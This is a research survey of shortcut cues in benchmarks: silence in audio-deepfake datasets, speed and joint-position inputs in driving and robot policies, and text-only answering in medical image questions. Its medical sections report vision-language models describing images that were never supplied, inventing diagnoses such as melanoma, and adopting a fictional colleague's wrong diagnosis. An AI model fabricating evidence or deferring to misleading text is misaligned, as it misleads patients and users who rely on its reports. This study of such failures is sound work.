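The silence cue comes more from the dataset than from the speech synthesis technology. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that fakes made with the synthesiser Tacotron 2 contain a smaller share of silence than real speech in the ASVspoof 2019 dataset, but about the same share as real speech in another dataset, FAD. The real recordings in FAD also contain less silence than those in ASVspoof.

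Müller and colleagues then trained three detectors on the sound itself. With full recordings, their error rates were between 5.9% and 8.3%. When the researchers trimmed the silence or used random 2.4-second excerpts, every error rate was at least 19%, worse than that of the network given only the length of the silence. One detector trained on full recordings had an error rate of 7.4% on full test recordings and 35.3% on trimmed ones. Training RawNet2, an established detector, on trimmed audio raised its error rate from 3.6% to 15.5%.

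The researchers also tried giving the detectors the length of the silence as an extra input, but this didn't improve their performance, presumably because they could already measure it from the sound. A developer who tested only the effect of adding or removing that input would wrongly conclude that silence didn't matter.

Only part of the lost accuracy came from a shortcut, the unequal length of the silences. Trimming the silences also removes legitimate evidence, because a recorded silence contains faint room noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesiser may imitate badly.

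### The 2026 retest

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, separated the effect of trimming the training audio from that of trimming the test audio. They used WavLM Base, a general speech model with 12 layers, and kept it frozen while training a small classifier on the features of each layer. In the ASVspoof test set, the median opening silence was 0.77 seconds for real speech and 0.05 seconds for fakes. The equal error rates for layer 4, in one of the two versions they tested, show the pattern:

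| Training audio | Tested on full audio | Tested on trimmed audio |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% |

The classifier trained on full audio makes about five times as many errors when the silence is removed. The error rate of the one trained on trimmed audio hardly changes, so it can't have been relying much on silence. It also does better than the first classifier on trimmed recordings, so part of the first one's extra errors came from learning to rely on silence rather than from a lack of evidence in the trimmed audio.

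Trimming only the test audio raised the error at every layer, by between 6.3 and 19.9 percentage points. A linear probe explained roughly 74% of the variation in the silence's length at every layer, so how well a layer encoded the silence did not predict how much its classifier's error would rise. The increase was about three times as large for the classifier on layer 1 as for the one on layer 4.

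Trimming silence can change the results when researchers rank layers to find where a speech model stores evidence that speech is fake. After trimming, layer 1 fell from sixth place to twelfth and layer 2 from fifth to tenth, so their earlier scores had depended heavily on silence. The best layer stayed the same under mild trimming, but a neighbouring layer ranked first under the strictest setting.

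Trimming doesn't fully remove the cue. If a click comes before a long pause, the software cuts at the click and keeps the pause. A classifier given only measurements of the remaining silence still reached an error rate of about 33% to 36%. Stricter trimming risks cutting into speech, and the strictest setting removed more than half of the typical real recording.

Elabid and Arar also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures. The cue is reversed in this collection, where the median opening silence is zero for real speech and 0.24 seconds for fakes. A classifier that had learned from the silences in ASVspoof did no better than chance, and did worse under some settings. Trimming the silence from both the training and test audio lowered the error at most layers, but the improvement was statistically clear in only 11 of 24 configurations.

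### Silent openings in fake videos

The cue is also reversed in FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, the source of the challenge dataset with the telltale file sizes. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, found that the fake videos begin with a very brief silence, which alone separates them from the real ones almost perfectly. In ASVspoof, silence is a sign of real audio, so a detector that learned either rule would be wrong about the other data.

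FakeAVCeleb includes videos with a fake picture, fake sound or both. In *DeepFake Doctor*, Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) found an opening silence in every type that has fake sound. They trained several versions of a simple detector that uses both picture and sound, and tested each on a type of fake left out of its training. One version scored an AUC of 0.9998 on real pictures with fake sound. Its score fell to 0.537, close to chance, when the researchers cut the opening silence from the test videos, so it had apparently learned very little about fake voices.

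To fix this, the researchers trained the detector on clips taken from random points in each video instead of always from the start, so the clips rarely included the opening silence. The detector then scored 0.939 on the same type of fake, and 0.926 after trimming. A developer who relied on the usual test with untrimmed videos would have rejected this better detector, because its score there fell from 0.9998 to 0.939. Detectors trained only on real videos avoid the problem altogether, because their training data doesn't show which class the silence belongs to.

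In DeepSpeak v1, a newer dataset, most real and fake videos begin with some silence, but the shortest silences were concentrated in two kinds of lip-synchronised fakes. For those fakes, trimming lowered AUC by 0.04 to 0.09 in detectors trained on the start of each video. Someone comparing only the overall distributions of silence length in real and fake videos could easily miss this.

### Locations stored in photographs

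Sometimes the file contains the answer. Phones can store a photograph's coordinates in its Exif tags, and a benchmark that asks where someone took the picture would be pointless if a model could read them. Most vision-language models receive only the pixels, but one that can run programs on the original file could read the tags.

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents EarthWhere, a test of 810 images with Exif tags and other metadata removed. The researchers cite privacy, because tools that locate photographs can help stalkers and other abusers. Removing the metadata also stops models from reading the answer from the tags.

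Qian and colleagues guard more directly against leakage from other added information. Some of the images come from videos in which a person works out a location step by step and may mention a hint, such as the country or the time of day. Qian and colleagues record these hints separately and give no credit for what a hint already reveals. If a model is given the hint that a picture is from China, scoring starts at the province and covers five levels, down to the street. A model that gets only the province and city right scores two out of five, or 0.4.

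Even with the tags removed, an image's source could hint at its location. The 310 street-level images come from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili. Most of the YouTube images show Europe or America, and most of the Bilibili images show China, so a logo or subtitle that identified the site would narrow down the location considerably. A model with web search might even find the original video, which reveals the answer.

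## Speed and position inputs in driving and robotics

A car's speed is a strong shortcut cue in recorded driving, but planning a safe path requires it. Developers therefore can't remove it as easily as a photograph's location tags, which a fair test doesn't need. The joint positions of a robot arm raise the same problem.

Most of the models in this section learn by imitation. Developers record a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm, then train a network to reproduce each recorded action from the inputs available just before it.

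### Why recent motion predicts the next action

If a car travelling at 10 metres per second accelerates at 1 m/s², it covers 10.5 metres in the first second, so a prediction that assumes constant speed is off by only half a metre. After three seconds, the prediction is off by 4.5 metres out of 34.5. Recorded cars range from stationary to fast-moving, so speed accounts for most of the difference between their paths, and the camera can only help predict the rest.

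Speed also contains information about the scene, because the driver has already reacted to what they saw. A driver who notices a red light slows down well before the line, so a model can predict the stop from the falling speed even without an image. Similarly, the orders in a hospital record reflect what a clinician has already noticed.

For a robot arm, the position cue is strongest when the demonstrations are similar. If the table and objects stay in the same place, the arm passes through nearly the same positions every time. A *policy*, the network that chooses the robot's actions, can then learn to close the gripper at a certain height instead of locating the object.

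### A planner without cameras

nuScenes is a public collection of real drives that researchers often use to test planners. The usual test is *open-loop*, meaning that the planner predicts the car's path for the next three seconds and the researchers compare it with what the human driver did. The predicted path never moves the car. An early model called AD-MLP matched the best planners on this test without using cameras, but it also received the car's recorded past path. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed that input because it came from a human driver. Their version, Ego-MLP, received only the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle (its heading), along with a driving command such as "turn left".

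They compared it with two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. The figures are averages over predictions one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Planner | Distance from the human's path | Predicted collisions | Predicted kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
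| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

On the two standard measures, distance and collisions, Ego-MLP did about as well as the best camera-based planners. Even the straight-ahead rule came closer to the human's path than either planner did with cameras alone. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. Cameras did help on the measure in the last column, which Li and colleagues added, because a planner without them is more likely to leave the road.

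Using the image can even worsen a planner's overall score because of the mix of test scenes. When the researchers trained their own simple camera-based planner to recognise the road map as well, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. The overall score got worse because turns made up only about 13% of the test scenes.

Li and colleagues also altered VAD's inputs one at a time. Simulated snow, fog, glare or rain increased the average distance from the human's path only from 0.37 to about 0.45 metres. With blank images it was 0.46 metres, even though the part of VAD that detects other road users had stopped working. Blank images also raised predicted collisions from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras were of some use.

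Changing the speed had a much larger effect. Halving the speed put the plan an average of 3.19 metres from the human's path, and setting the speed to zero put the plan 6.16 metres away, almost twice as far. The length of the plan was therefore nearly proportional to the speed VAD received. At a stated speed of 100 m/s, the average error was 208 metres, even though the images still showed an ordinary street.

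Some of this sensitivity is appropriate, because a car actually moving at half the speed will cover half the distance. But it is worrying that the images did so little to correct a false value. Newer models have the same weakness. When *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gave vision-language models a false value for the car's current speed, their speed predictions became worse than a random reference. The tests used either one camera frame or five. The failure with five frames is stronger evidence of the weakness, because a single frame contains little information about speed.

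Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained vision-language models on nuPlan, a larger collection of real drives. A model trained without images scored 92.9 on the open-loop test, compared with 92.6 for one that received images and wrote out its reasoning. In a *closed-loop* simulation, where the plan moves the simulated car, they scored 92.5 and 92.4, though the other road users did not react to the car. Removing the car's current and past motion from the inputs, while keeping the images and the navigation goal, lowered the open-loop score to 57.7 and the closed-loop score to 81.3.

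Song and colleagues then added a sideways velocity, equal to 10% of the car's speed, to one model's input. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false velocity would have carried the car. A shift that large isn't physically justified, so it is better evidence of a shortcut than sensitivity to speed alone.

### An obstacle in the lane

These experiments don't show whether the planners fail to detect what is in front of them or detect it but don't use it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in Alpamayo-1.5, a *vision-language-action model* from NVIDIA. Such models take images and text and produce actions, in this case a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Alpamayo-1.5 also receives the car's recent motion and writes out its reasoning before it plans.

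The researchers built matched scenes in a driving simulator. The scenes in each pair had the same site, rendering, car motion and speed history, and differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. Any difference in the plan must therefore come from the obstacle. The main set had 144 scenes with an obstacle and 24 without, at six sites.

A linear probe on the model's visual features separated scenes with and without the obstacle almost perfectly (AUC 0.998). Yet 58.1% of the planned paths entered the obstacle's *footprint*, the ground it occupied, and at six new sites 65.0% did. This is an unusually clear case of a model encoding the intended evidence but barely relying on it.

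Some of those paths were unavoidable. At 8 metres, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late. The model generates a path from random noise over several steps. To find out how many collisions it could have avoided, the researchers nudged the path at each step to reduce a penalty for driving beyond a safe stopping point, without changing the model's weights. With the obstacle's exact position supplied, this lowered the share of paths entering the footprint from 58.1% to 14.5%. All the remaining cases were at 8 metres, where a car or truck left no room to stop. So the model could produce a braking plan in most cases where it had failed to.

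An open-loop test might exaggerate the danger, because a real car could correct its plan as it approached. Cercola and colleagues therefore ran the model in closed-loop reconstructions of real drives. In one test they placed a stationary car 40 metres ahead, and front collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. Stopping would have required gentle braking of at most 1.4 m/s². In another test, a car from the recording stopped instead of driving on. The model hit it in 13 of the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a crash, and slowed by only about 2 m/s. With the nudging switched on, the model did not hit the car in any of the 24 scenes.

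The AUC of 0.998 shows that the features distinguish an obstacle from an empty road, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests. A trigger that used the same features to start the braking automatically worked at new sites in the simulator but not in the reconstructed drives. After retraining on those drives, it still distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped cars from cars driving ahead. The model may therefore encode that something is there without clearly encoding that the car has to stop for it.

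### Speed versus steering

Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time from 120 recorded clips to measure how much the plan depended on each. Removing the motion history changed the *longitudinal* plan (how far the car travels along the road) about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. On 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense crowds, the ratio was about twelve. The difference mostly disappeared for sideways movement.

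The likely reason is that past motion is a poor guide to steering. It shows that the car is already turning, but not that the road bends in 30 metres. The model therefore has to learn to use the camera to steer correctly, whereas it can estimate the distance travelled well by assuming constant speed. The clips included real curves, so the camera images contained useful information about steering.

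The ratio of ten does not measure how unsafe the model is, because a sound planner that suddenly lost its speed reading would also change its plan a great deal. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. This result does not measure safety either, because most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, which a good driver would pass. The matched scenes are better evidence because the obstacle in them required a response.

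Those parked cars also show why ordinary tests on recorded drives miss the failure. Human drivers rarely approach a stationary obstacle at speed, and nuScenes contains only a handful of frames in which one does. When there is something to stop for, the driver has usually begun to slow down, so a model that continues the recorded deceleration appears to respond to the obstacle. Only a test that changes the obstacle and keeps the speed history fixed can distinguish continuing the deceleration from responding to the obstacle.

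Two other driving models had related problems. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without an obstacle, but changing its speed input changed how often it braked. VaVAM has no speed input and plans from video. It entered the obstacle's footprint less often than Alpamayo-1.5 on recorded scenes, but in closed-loop tests it collided just as often and usually left the road. When the researchers replaced the moving video with one repeated frame, its planned paths became too short to reach the obstacle. VaVAM apparently infers its speed from changes between frames, so leaving out the speed input does not remove the cue.

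Cercola and colleagues did not test the latest version of the model. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) compares its own planner with a newer one, Alpamayo 2 Super, but both of its safety benchmarks are open-loop. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) includes tests of its planner with altered speed, a step towards making such checks routine.

### Robots that memorise where to reach

Robot policies usually receive camera images together with the robot's *proprioceptive state*, such as its joint angles and the position of its hand. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing this input. They trained a widely used policy called π0 to put a pen in a holder, using demonstrations at a table height of 80 centimetres, then raised or lowered the table. Each cell gives the number of successes in 30 attempts.

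| Policy | 72 cm | 80 cm (as in training) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With position input | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Position input shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Random noise of up to 5 cm on the height in training | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| No position input, ordinary wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No position input, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row is the most informative. The researchers changed only the reported position, adjusting it for the new table height, and the policy went from always failing to always succeeding. The images had already contained enough information, but the position input had overridden them.

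Across the real-robot tasks, removing the position input raised average success from 0% to 85% at new table heights, and from 6% to 64% when objects or arms were moved horizontally. Policies with and without the input did about equally well under the training conditions, so the difference would not have appeared in a conventional test. Collecting demonstrations at heights from 75 to 84 centimetres helped surprisingly little, and success on the pen task was 12% at 72 and 90 centimetres.

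Removing the input works only if the policy outputs hand movements relative to the hand's current position and the cameras show everything the task needs. With joint angles as the output, the same view of the table requires different joint movements at different heights, and the policy never succeeded at new heights. With only an overhead camera, it succeeded in 22% of attempts at new heights.

The overhead camera could itself cause failures. With the table at 100 centimetres, a policy using that camera and two wide-angle wrist cameras always failed, while one using only the wrist cameras always succeeded. Moving the table changes the overhead view, but a wrist camera follows the hand and can keep nearly the same view as in training. Zhao, Lu and colleagues warn, however, that a policy relying on vision alone may need more training to handle a new background.

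Position can also determine which hand a robot uses. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, trained a humanoid robot to pick up an apple that could be on its left or right. Their first dataset used two starting poses, each paired with only one side, and the resulting policies succeeded in 6% to 14% of attempts over six test poses. A new dataset of almost the same size paired each of eight poses with both sides, and success rose to between 63% and 73%. The new data also covered more poses, so removing the link between pose and side may not explain the whole gain.

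The bias persisted in some cases. From one starting pose, a policy trained on the new data still reached with its right hand for an apple on the left in seven of eight attempts. Changing two joints of the right arm to their values in another pose reduced this to none of four, while changing two other joints made no difference. The reverse swap produced the bias in a pose that had not shown it. The number of attempts was small. Moving the joints also changes the camera images, so the test identifies the arm's pose as the cue but not whether the policy gets it from the joint readings or the images.

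### How one input suppresses another

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, explain why adding the position can leave a policy worse at using its camera. In a simplified version of their argument, the predicted movement is p + v, where p comes from the position branch of the network and v from the vision branch. If the correct movement is a, the training error is (p + v − a)², and training adjusts the vision branch in proportion to

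2(p + v − a)

Suppose the correct movement is 10 millimetres and both branches initially output zero. The vision branch then receives a gradient of size 20. The position branch learns faster because its input is a short list of precise numbers. Once it supplies 9 of the 10 millimetres, the gradient to the vision branch falls to 2, even though that branch has learned nothing yet. Demonstrations make it easy to predict the movement from position because the arm is already heading for an object the demonstrator can see, so its position partly reveals the target.

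Li and colleagues saw signs of the same process in driving. Their planner learned much faster when it received the car's motion as an input. Its visual features then concentrated on the area immediately around the car, often behind it, instead of the road ahead.

Lu and colleagues tested when the suppression matters. They had a vision-only policy carry out a simulated assembly task, but for ten time steps replaced its actions with those of a policy that also received the position. The switch did little harm while the arm was moving steadily in one direction, but noticeably lowered the success rate when the arm had to locate the next part. Over whole tasks, the policy with both inputs did worse on average than the vision-only policy, for example 78% against 92% on picking up and placing an object.

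During the first half of training, their remedy weakens updates to the position branch at moments when the robot changes its motion. Success on the pick-and-place task rose to 94%, slightly above vision alone. To check whether the improvement came from vision, they froze each policy's vision branch and trained a new output on it. On the assembly task with objects in unfamiliar places, the vision branch reached 45% after ordinary training and 69% after the modified training. The position input was therefore useful as long as it didn't interfere with learning from vision. Weakening its updates too much made training unstable.

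### When position input helps

In other experiments, a position input improved a policy even without this remedy. In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried feeding inputs into different parts of a model that combines a vision-language model with a separate policy module. They tested it on LIBERO-plus, which changes conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and object layout after training. The success rate was 80.5% without position input, 87.7% when the vision-language model received it, and 83.4% when the policy module received the robot's past actions instead.

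Wu and colleagues suggest that this explains the apparent conflict with Zhao, Lu and colleagues, whose policies received the position only in the policy module. There, the policy can use the position without the image, whereas the vision-language model has to combine the two. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Even in the policy module, the added input improved the LIBERO-plus score and lowered only the original LIBERO score, from 97.6% to 96.2%. The two modules also received different information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the input enters.

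*How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) controlled this better by feeding the same kind of information into the model at five entry points. On 45 simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate was 54.6% without position input and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it, depending on the entry point. Only the largest gain, from writing the position into the text prompt, was statistically clear.

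On 20 longer tasks, the best entry point depended on how much history the model received. The baseline without position was 28.4%.

| Position input | Into the vision-language model | Into the action module |
|---|---|---|
| Current position only | 34.4% | 28.2% |
| Last eight positions | 33.8% | 39.0% |

Eight copies of the current position in the action module gave only 30.8%, so most of the improvement came from the history itself. Much longer histories, of up to 96 positions, reduced success on the shorter tasks, especially those requiring precise control of knobs and switches. Zhao, Chen and colleagues note an older finding that imitation policies given a history can copy their own recent movements instead of responding to the scene. Most of their comparisons are based on a single training run, and none used a real robot.

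The training data may explain more of the disagreement than the entry point does. The pen demonstrations all used the same table height and holder location, so position was an almost perfect cue until somebody moved the table. The kitchen tasks varied the room, the objects and the robot's starting position, which makes a memorised path much less useful. On the ordinary LIBERO test, where nothing shifts after training, Zhao, Lu and colleagues themselves found similar success rates with position input (93.8%) and without it (94.5%). A direct test would be to train models with each of the five entry points on demonstrations from a single table height, then raise the table.

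## Answering questions about images without the image

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a written question about it. The question's wording can reveal the answer. If most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", a model can score well on them by always answering "yes". *MedQA-MM* cites studies from 2016 to 2018 in which such patterns let models reach high accuracy with little use of the picture.

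Medical questions usually come with more text, such as a case history and a list of answer options. A *partial-input test* withholds one or more inputs, for example the image, to measure how much this text reveals about the answer.

### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading vision-language models questions about images without supplying the images. The models often described the missing image in detail and answered from that description, which the researchers call a *mirage*. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas number. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

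The *mirage rate* is the share of responses that neither mention the missing image nor express any uncertainty. Asadi and colleagues measured it with 200 questions in 20 categories, using GPT-5 to judge the responses. All the leading models averaged more than 60%. With a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most reached 90% to 100%. The models detected the missing image more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through the developer interface, but they lost most of that advantage when told in the prompt that there was one attachment.

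Invented medical findings were often serious. The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including a chest X-ray and a photograph of a mole, and told it that an image was attached when none was. Diseases were much more common in its answers than normal results, and they included heart attacks and melanomas. The same could happen in a real system if an upload failed without an error message.

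Later studies found similar rates and tried to lower them. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models. Their detector uses CLIP to check whether the image fits the question and withholds the answer if it doesn't, which cut the rate to 7.5%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead trained models to refuse, which lowered the rate on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The training also made models refuse some questions that had valid images. Neither remedy helps when the right image is present but the text reveals the answer.

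### How much accuracy remains

The *mirage score* compares a model's accuracy on the same benchmark without and with the images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without seeing the images. With the images, it answered 61.5% correctly, so its mirage score is 43.8/61.5, or 71%.

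Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

These scores aren't corrected for lucky guesses. The researchers used 430 yes-or-no test questions from VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 71% (50/70). MicroVQA has up to five options per question, so random guessing gives at least 20%. Subtracting 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy both with and without the images lowers its mirage score from 71% to 57%.

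The researchers also report that accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added, for every combination of model and benchmark. This would put every mirage score above 50%, but some of their counts give lower scores. Gemini-3-Pro answered about 32% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images (335 questions) and 68.8% with them, a mirage score of 47%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, the same calculation gives 49%. The counts come from the part of the study that repaired the benchmarks, so they may be from a separate run.

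Many of the prompts required the model to choose an answer, so a high mirage score is better evidence about the questions than about the model. It shows that the text is enough for many correct answers, but a model that can answer from text may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

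The most striking result in *Mirage* concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Pal, Lee and colleagues (*ReXVQA*, 2025) had GPT-4o write the questions from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays, so that it could not misread the images and invent findings.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 public training questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions.

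The radiologists were probably the three residents (doctors still in specialist training) in the reader study by Pal and colleagues. They scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on 200 cases. MedGemma, a medical model from Google that received the X-rays, scored 83.8%.

The text-only model is a cue-only baseline, like the hip fracture model that received only process variables. It scored above the residents' average using only regularities in the questions and options, so a high score on ReXVQA is not, by itself, evidence that a model can read X-rays.

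Some of these regularities may come from the reports. More than a third of the questions ask about findings that are absent, and radiologists routinely rule out the same few conditions, such as a collapsed lung, so a model could learn which findings are usually absent. One general model, Eagle2, scored 86% on questions about absent findings and 54% on questions about findings that were present, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Radiologists who checked 200 questions against the X-rays found only one mismatch. That check couldn't reveal the problem, because a question can match its X-ray and still be answerable without it.

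The experiment doesn't show how general models reach their answers. The text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, whereas the residents had not practised on them, and most of the general models presumably hadn't been trained on them either. The text-only model could therefore have learned patterns in this benchmark that the others had no chance to learn. A more direct test would be to give MedGemma the same questions without the X-rays. Without that test, we can't tell whether its score comes from the X-rays, the text or both.

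### Why guessing lowered the scores

Developers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out and not mentioning it. They tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, and it was less accurate on all three when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without being told to guess in 23 subjects, worse in five, and equally well in two.

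The researchers suggest that when the model is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues in the question. When the prompt implies that there is an image, they suggest that the model describes one that would fit the question and the options, perhaps drawing on patterns it has learned from similar tests. One result that supports this idea is that Gemini-3-Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, as expected if it had learned that benchmark's patterns or seen some of its questions in training.

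But this explanation is inferred from the models' answers, and simpler ones are possible. The guessing prompt also asked for a reason, and a model prompted to guess without the evidence may commit to an answer less often. The comparison used only one model. Whatever the cause, developers who rely on a guessing prompt will probably miss some questions a model can answer from text.

### What each part of a medical question gives away

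*MedQA-MM* separated the contributions of the question text (including any case history), the answer options and the image. It used 7,706 questions from six collections, including the picture quizzes of the medical journals New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. The figures are averages over 13 configurations of open models, with some models run both with and without extended reasoning.

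| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question text, options and image | 62.63% |
| Question text and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Random choice | about 22% |

Without the image, the models kept 86% of their full accuracy, or 79% after subtracting chance accuracy from both scores. The image added 8.7 percentage points when the models already had the question text, but 14.1 points when they had only the options. The question text apparently contains some of the same information as the image.

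Stronger models gained more from the image. GPT-5.4, which is not in the averages, rose from 61.6% to 73.3% accuracy with the image, while the smallest Qwen3-VL model rose only from 35.4% to 37.5%. The small model kept 94% of its accuracy without the image, compared with 84% for GPT-5.4. A high percentage here can simply mean that a model is bad at reading images.

The options alone also gave clues to the right answer. Guides to writing exams have long warned that the right answer tends to stand out, for instance because it is longer and more specific. When the researchers lengthened one or two wrong options in each of 306 questions, models chose the lengthened ones 9.5 percentage points more often. A small model they trained to answer from the options and the name of the collection scored 38.1% overall and 57.8% on the MedThinkVQA collection, where chance is 20%.

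Training on these collections helped less when the model could read the question text. A second trained model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, scored 53.8% on held-out questions when given only the text and options. Without this training, Qwen3.5-9B scored about 50.7% from text on the full set. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but it suggests that general medical knowledge accounts for most of the text-only score. AMBOSS may be an exception, since the trained model scored 87.8% on that collection without the images.

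### When the text contradicts the image

Withholding the image shows what a model can do without it. To find out whether a model follows the image or the text when they disagree, researchers have to change one of them. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-4V Turbo, an early vision-language model from OpenAI.

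The model first answered 945 NEJM picture questions, each with five options. It got 63% right with text and image, 48% with text alone and 37% with the image alone. Human respondents, who had both, averaged 49%. When the text was only a short question such as "What is the diagnosis?", the model did no better with both inputs than with the image alone, and it did worse than the humans. When the text was long and informative, adding the image did not improve the model's accuracy. The humans' accuracy did not rise with the length of the text. However, the texts were not randomly assigned, so the cases with long texts may have had harder images.

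The researchers then added misleading text to the 348 questions that the model had answered correctly from the image alone. When a fictional colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's suggestion in 68% of cases. A made-up patient history pointing to the wrong disease lowered accuracy to 6.8%.

The starting figure of 100% exaggerates the drop because the researchers selected questions the model had answered correctly. If the model either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the five options, a score of 37% would mean it knew about 21% of the answers and guessed another 16% correctly. Roughly two in five of the selected answers would then have been lucky guesses, which might have changed in a second run even without misleading text. But luck can't explain a fall to 6.8%, or why so many of the new answers matched the colleague's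 suggestion.

Giving the text some weight is reasonable, since a real patient history is evidence. But GPT-4V Turbo often changed its answer even when the image was clear, and it seldom pointed out the conflict. It is an old model, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current models behave.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did the reverse with newer models, changing the image and keeping the text. They chose 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers present this drop as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its original answers and scored far below 51.7%. GPT-5 therefore followed the new image about half the time, and it may have made some of its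 errors because the new images were harder to read.

### Probing the model and fading the image

A model might also answer from text when the image is present, and its output wouldn't necessarily reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model replied that it couldn't answer.

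They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the model's internal activations while the image was present. To prevent the topic from giving away the label, they paired rephrased versions of the same question about the same image that had received different labels. Probes on the model's main stream of activations were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that read only the model's written response was right 45% to 67% of the time.

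Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, scoring up to 97%. This score is less impressive because the label also came from comparing the responses with and without the image. The label is also imperfect, since a model can give the same answer both times because the text and the image both support it, without ignoring either.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from the text and disregards the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Part of their evidence is a measure of how much the question text helps the model find the right answer:

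PHI = log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average PHI was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. With natural logarithms, this means the question typically multiplied the probability of the right answer by about 3.3. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the question made the right answer less likely. Yet mirages were common on VQA-RAD, and the probes found them most easily there. The researchers take this as a sign of false images, but they call the two causes a hypothesis and the evidence correlational. The probes show that the models encode something related to mirages, but nobody has altered that internal signal to see whether the answer changes.

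Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, removed the image gradually instead, adding noise or blur in 14 steps, the last of which was a completely black picture. Their main results cover one model, MedGemma, and only questions it answered correctly and confidently with the clean image. Each question had an "I don't know" option.

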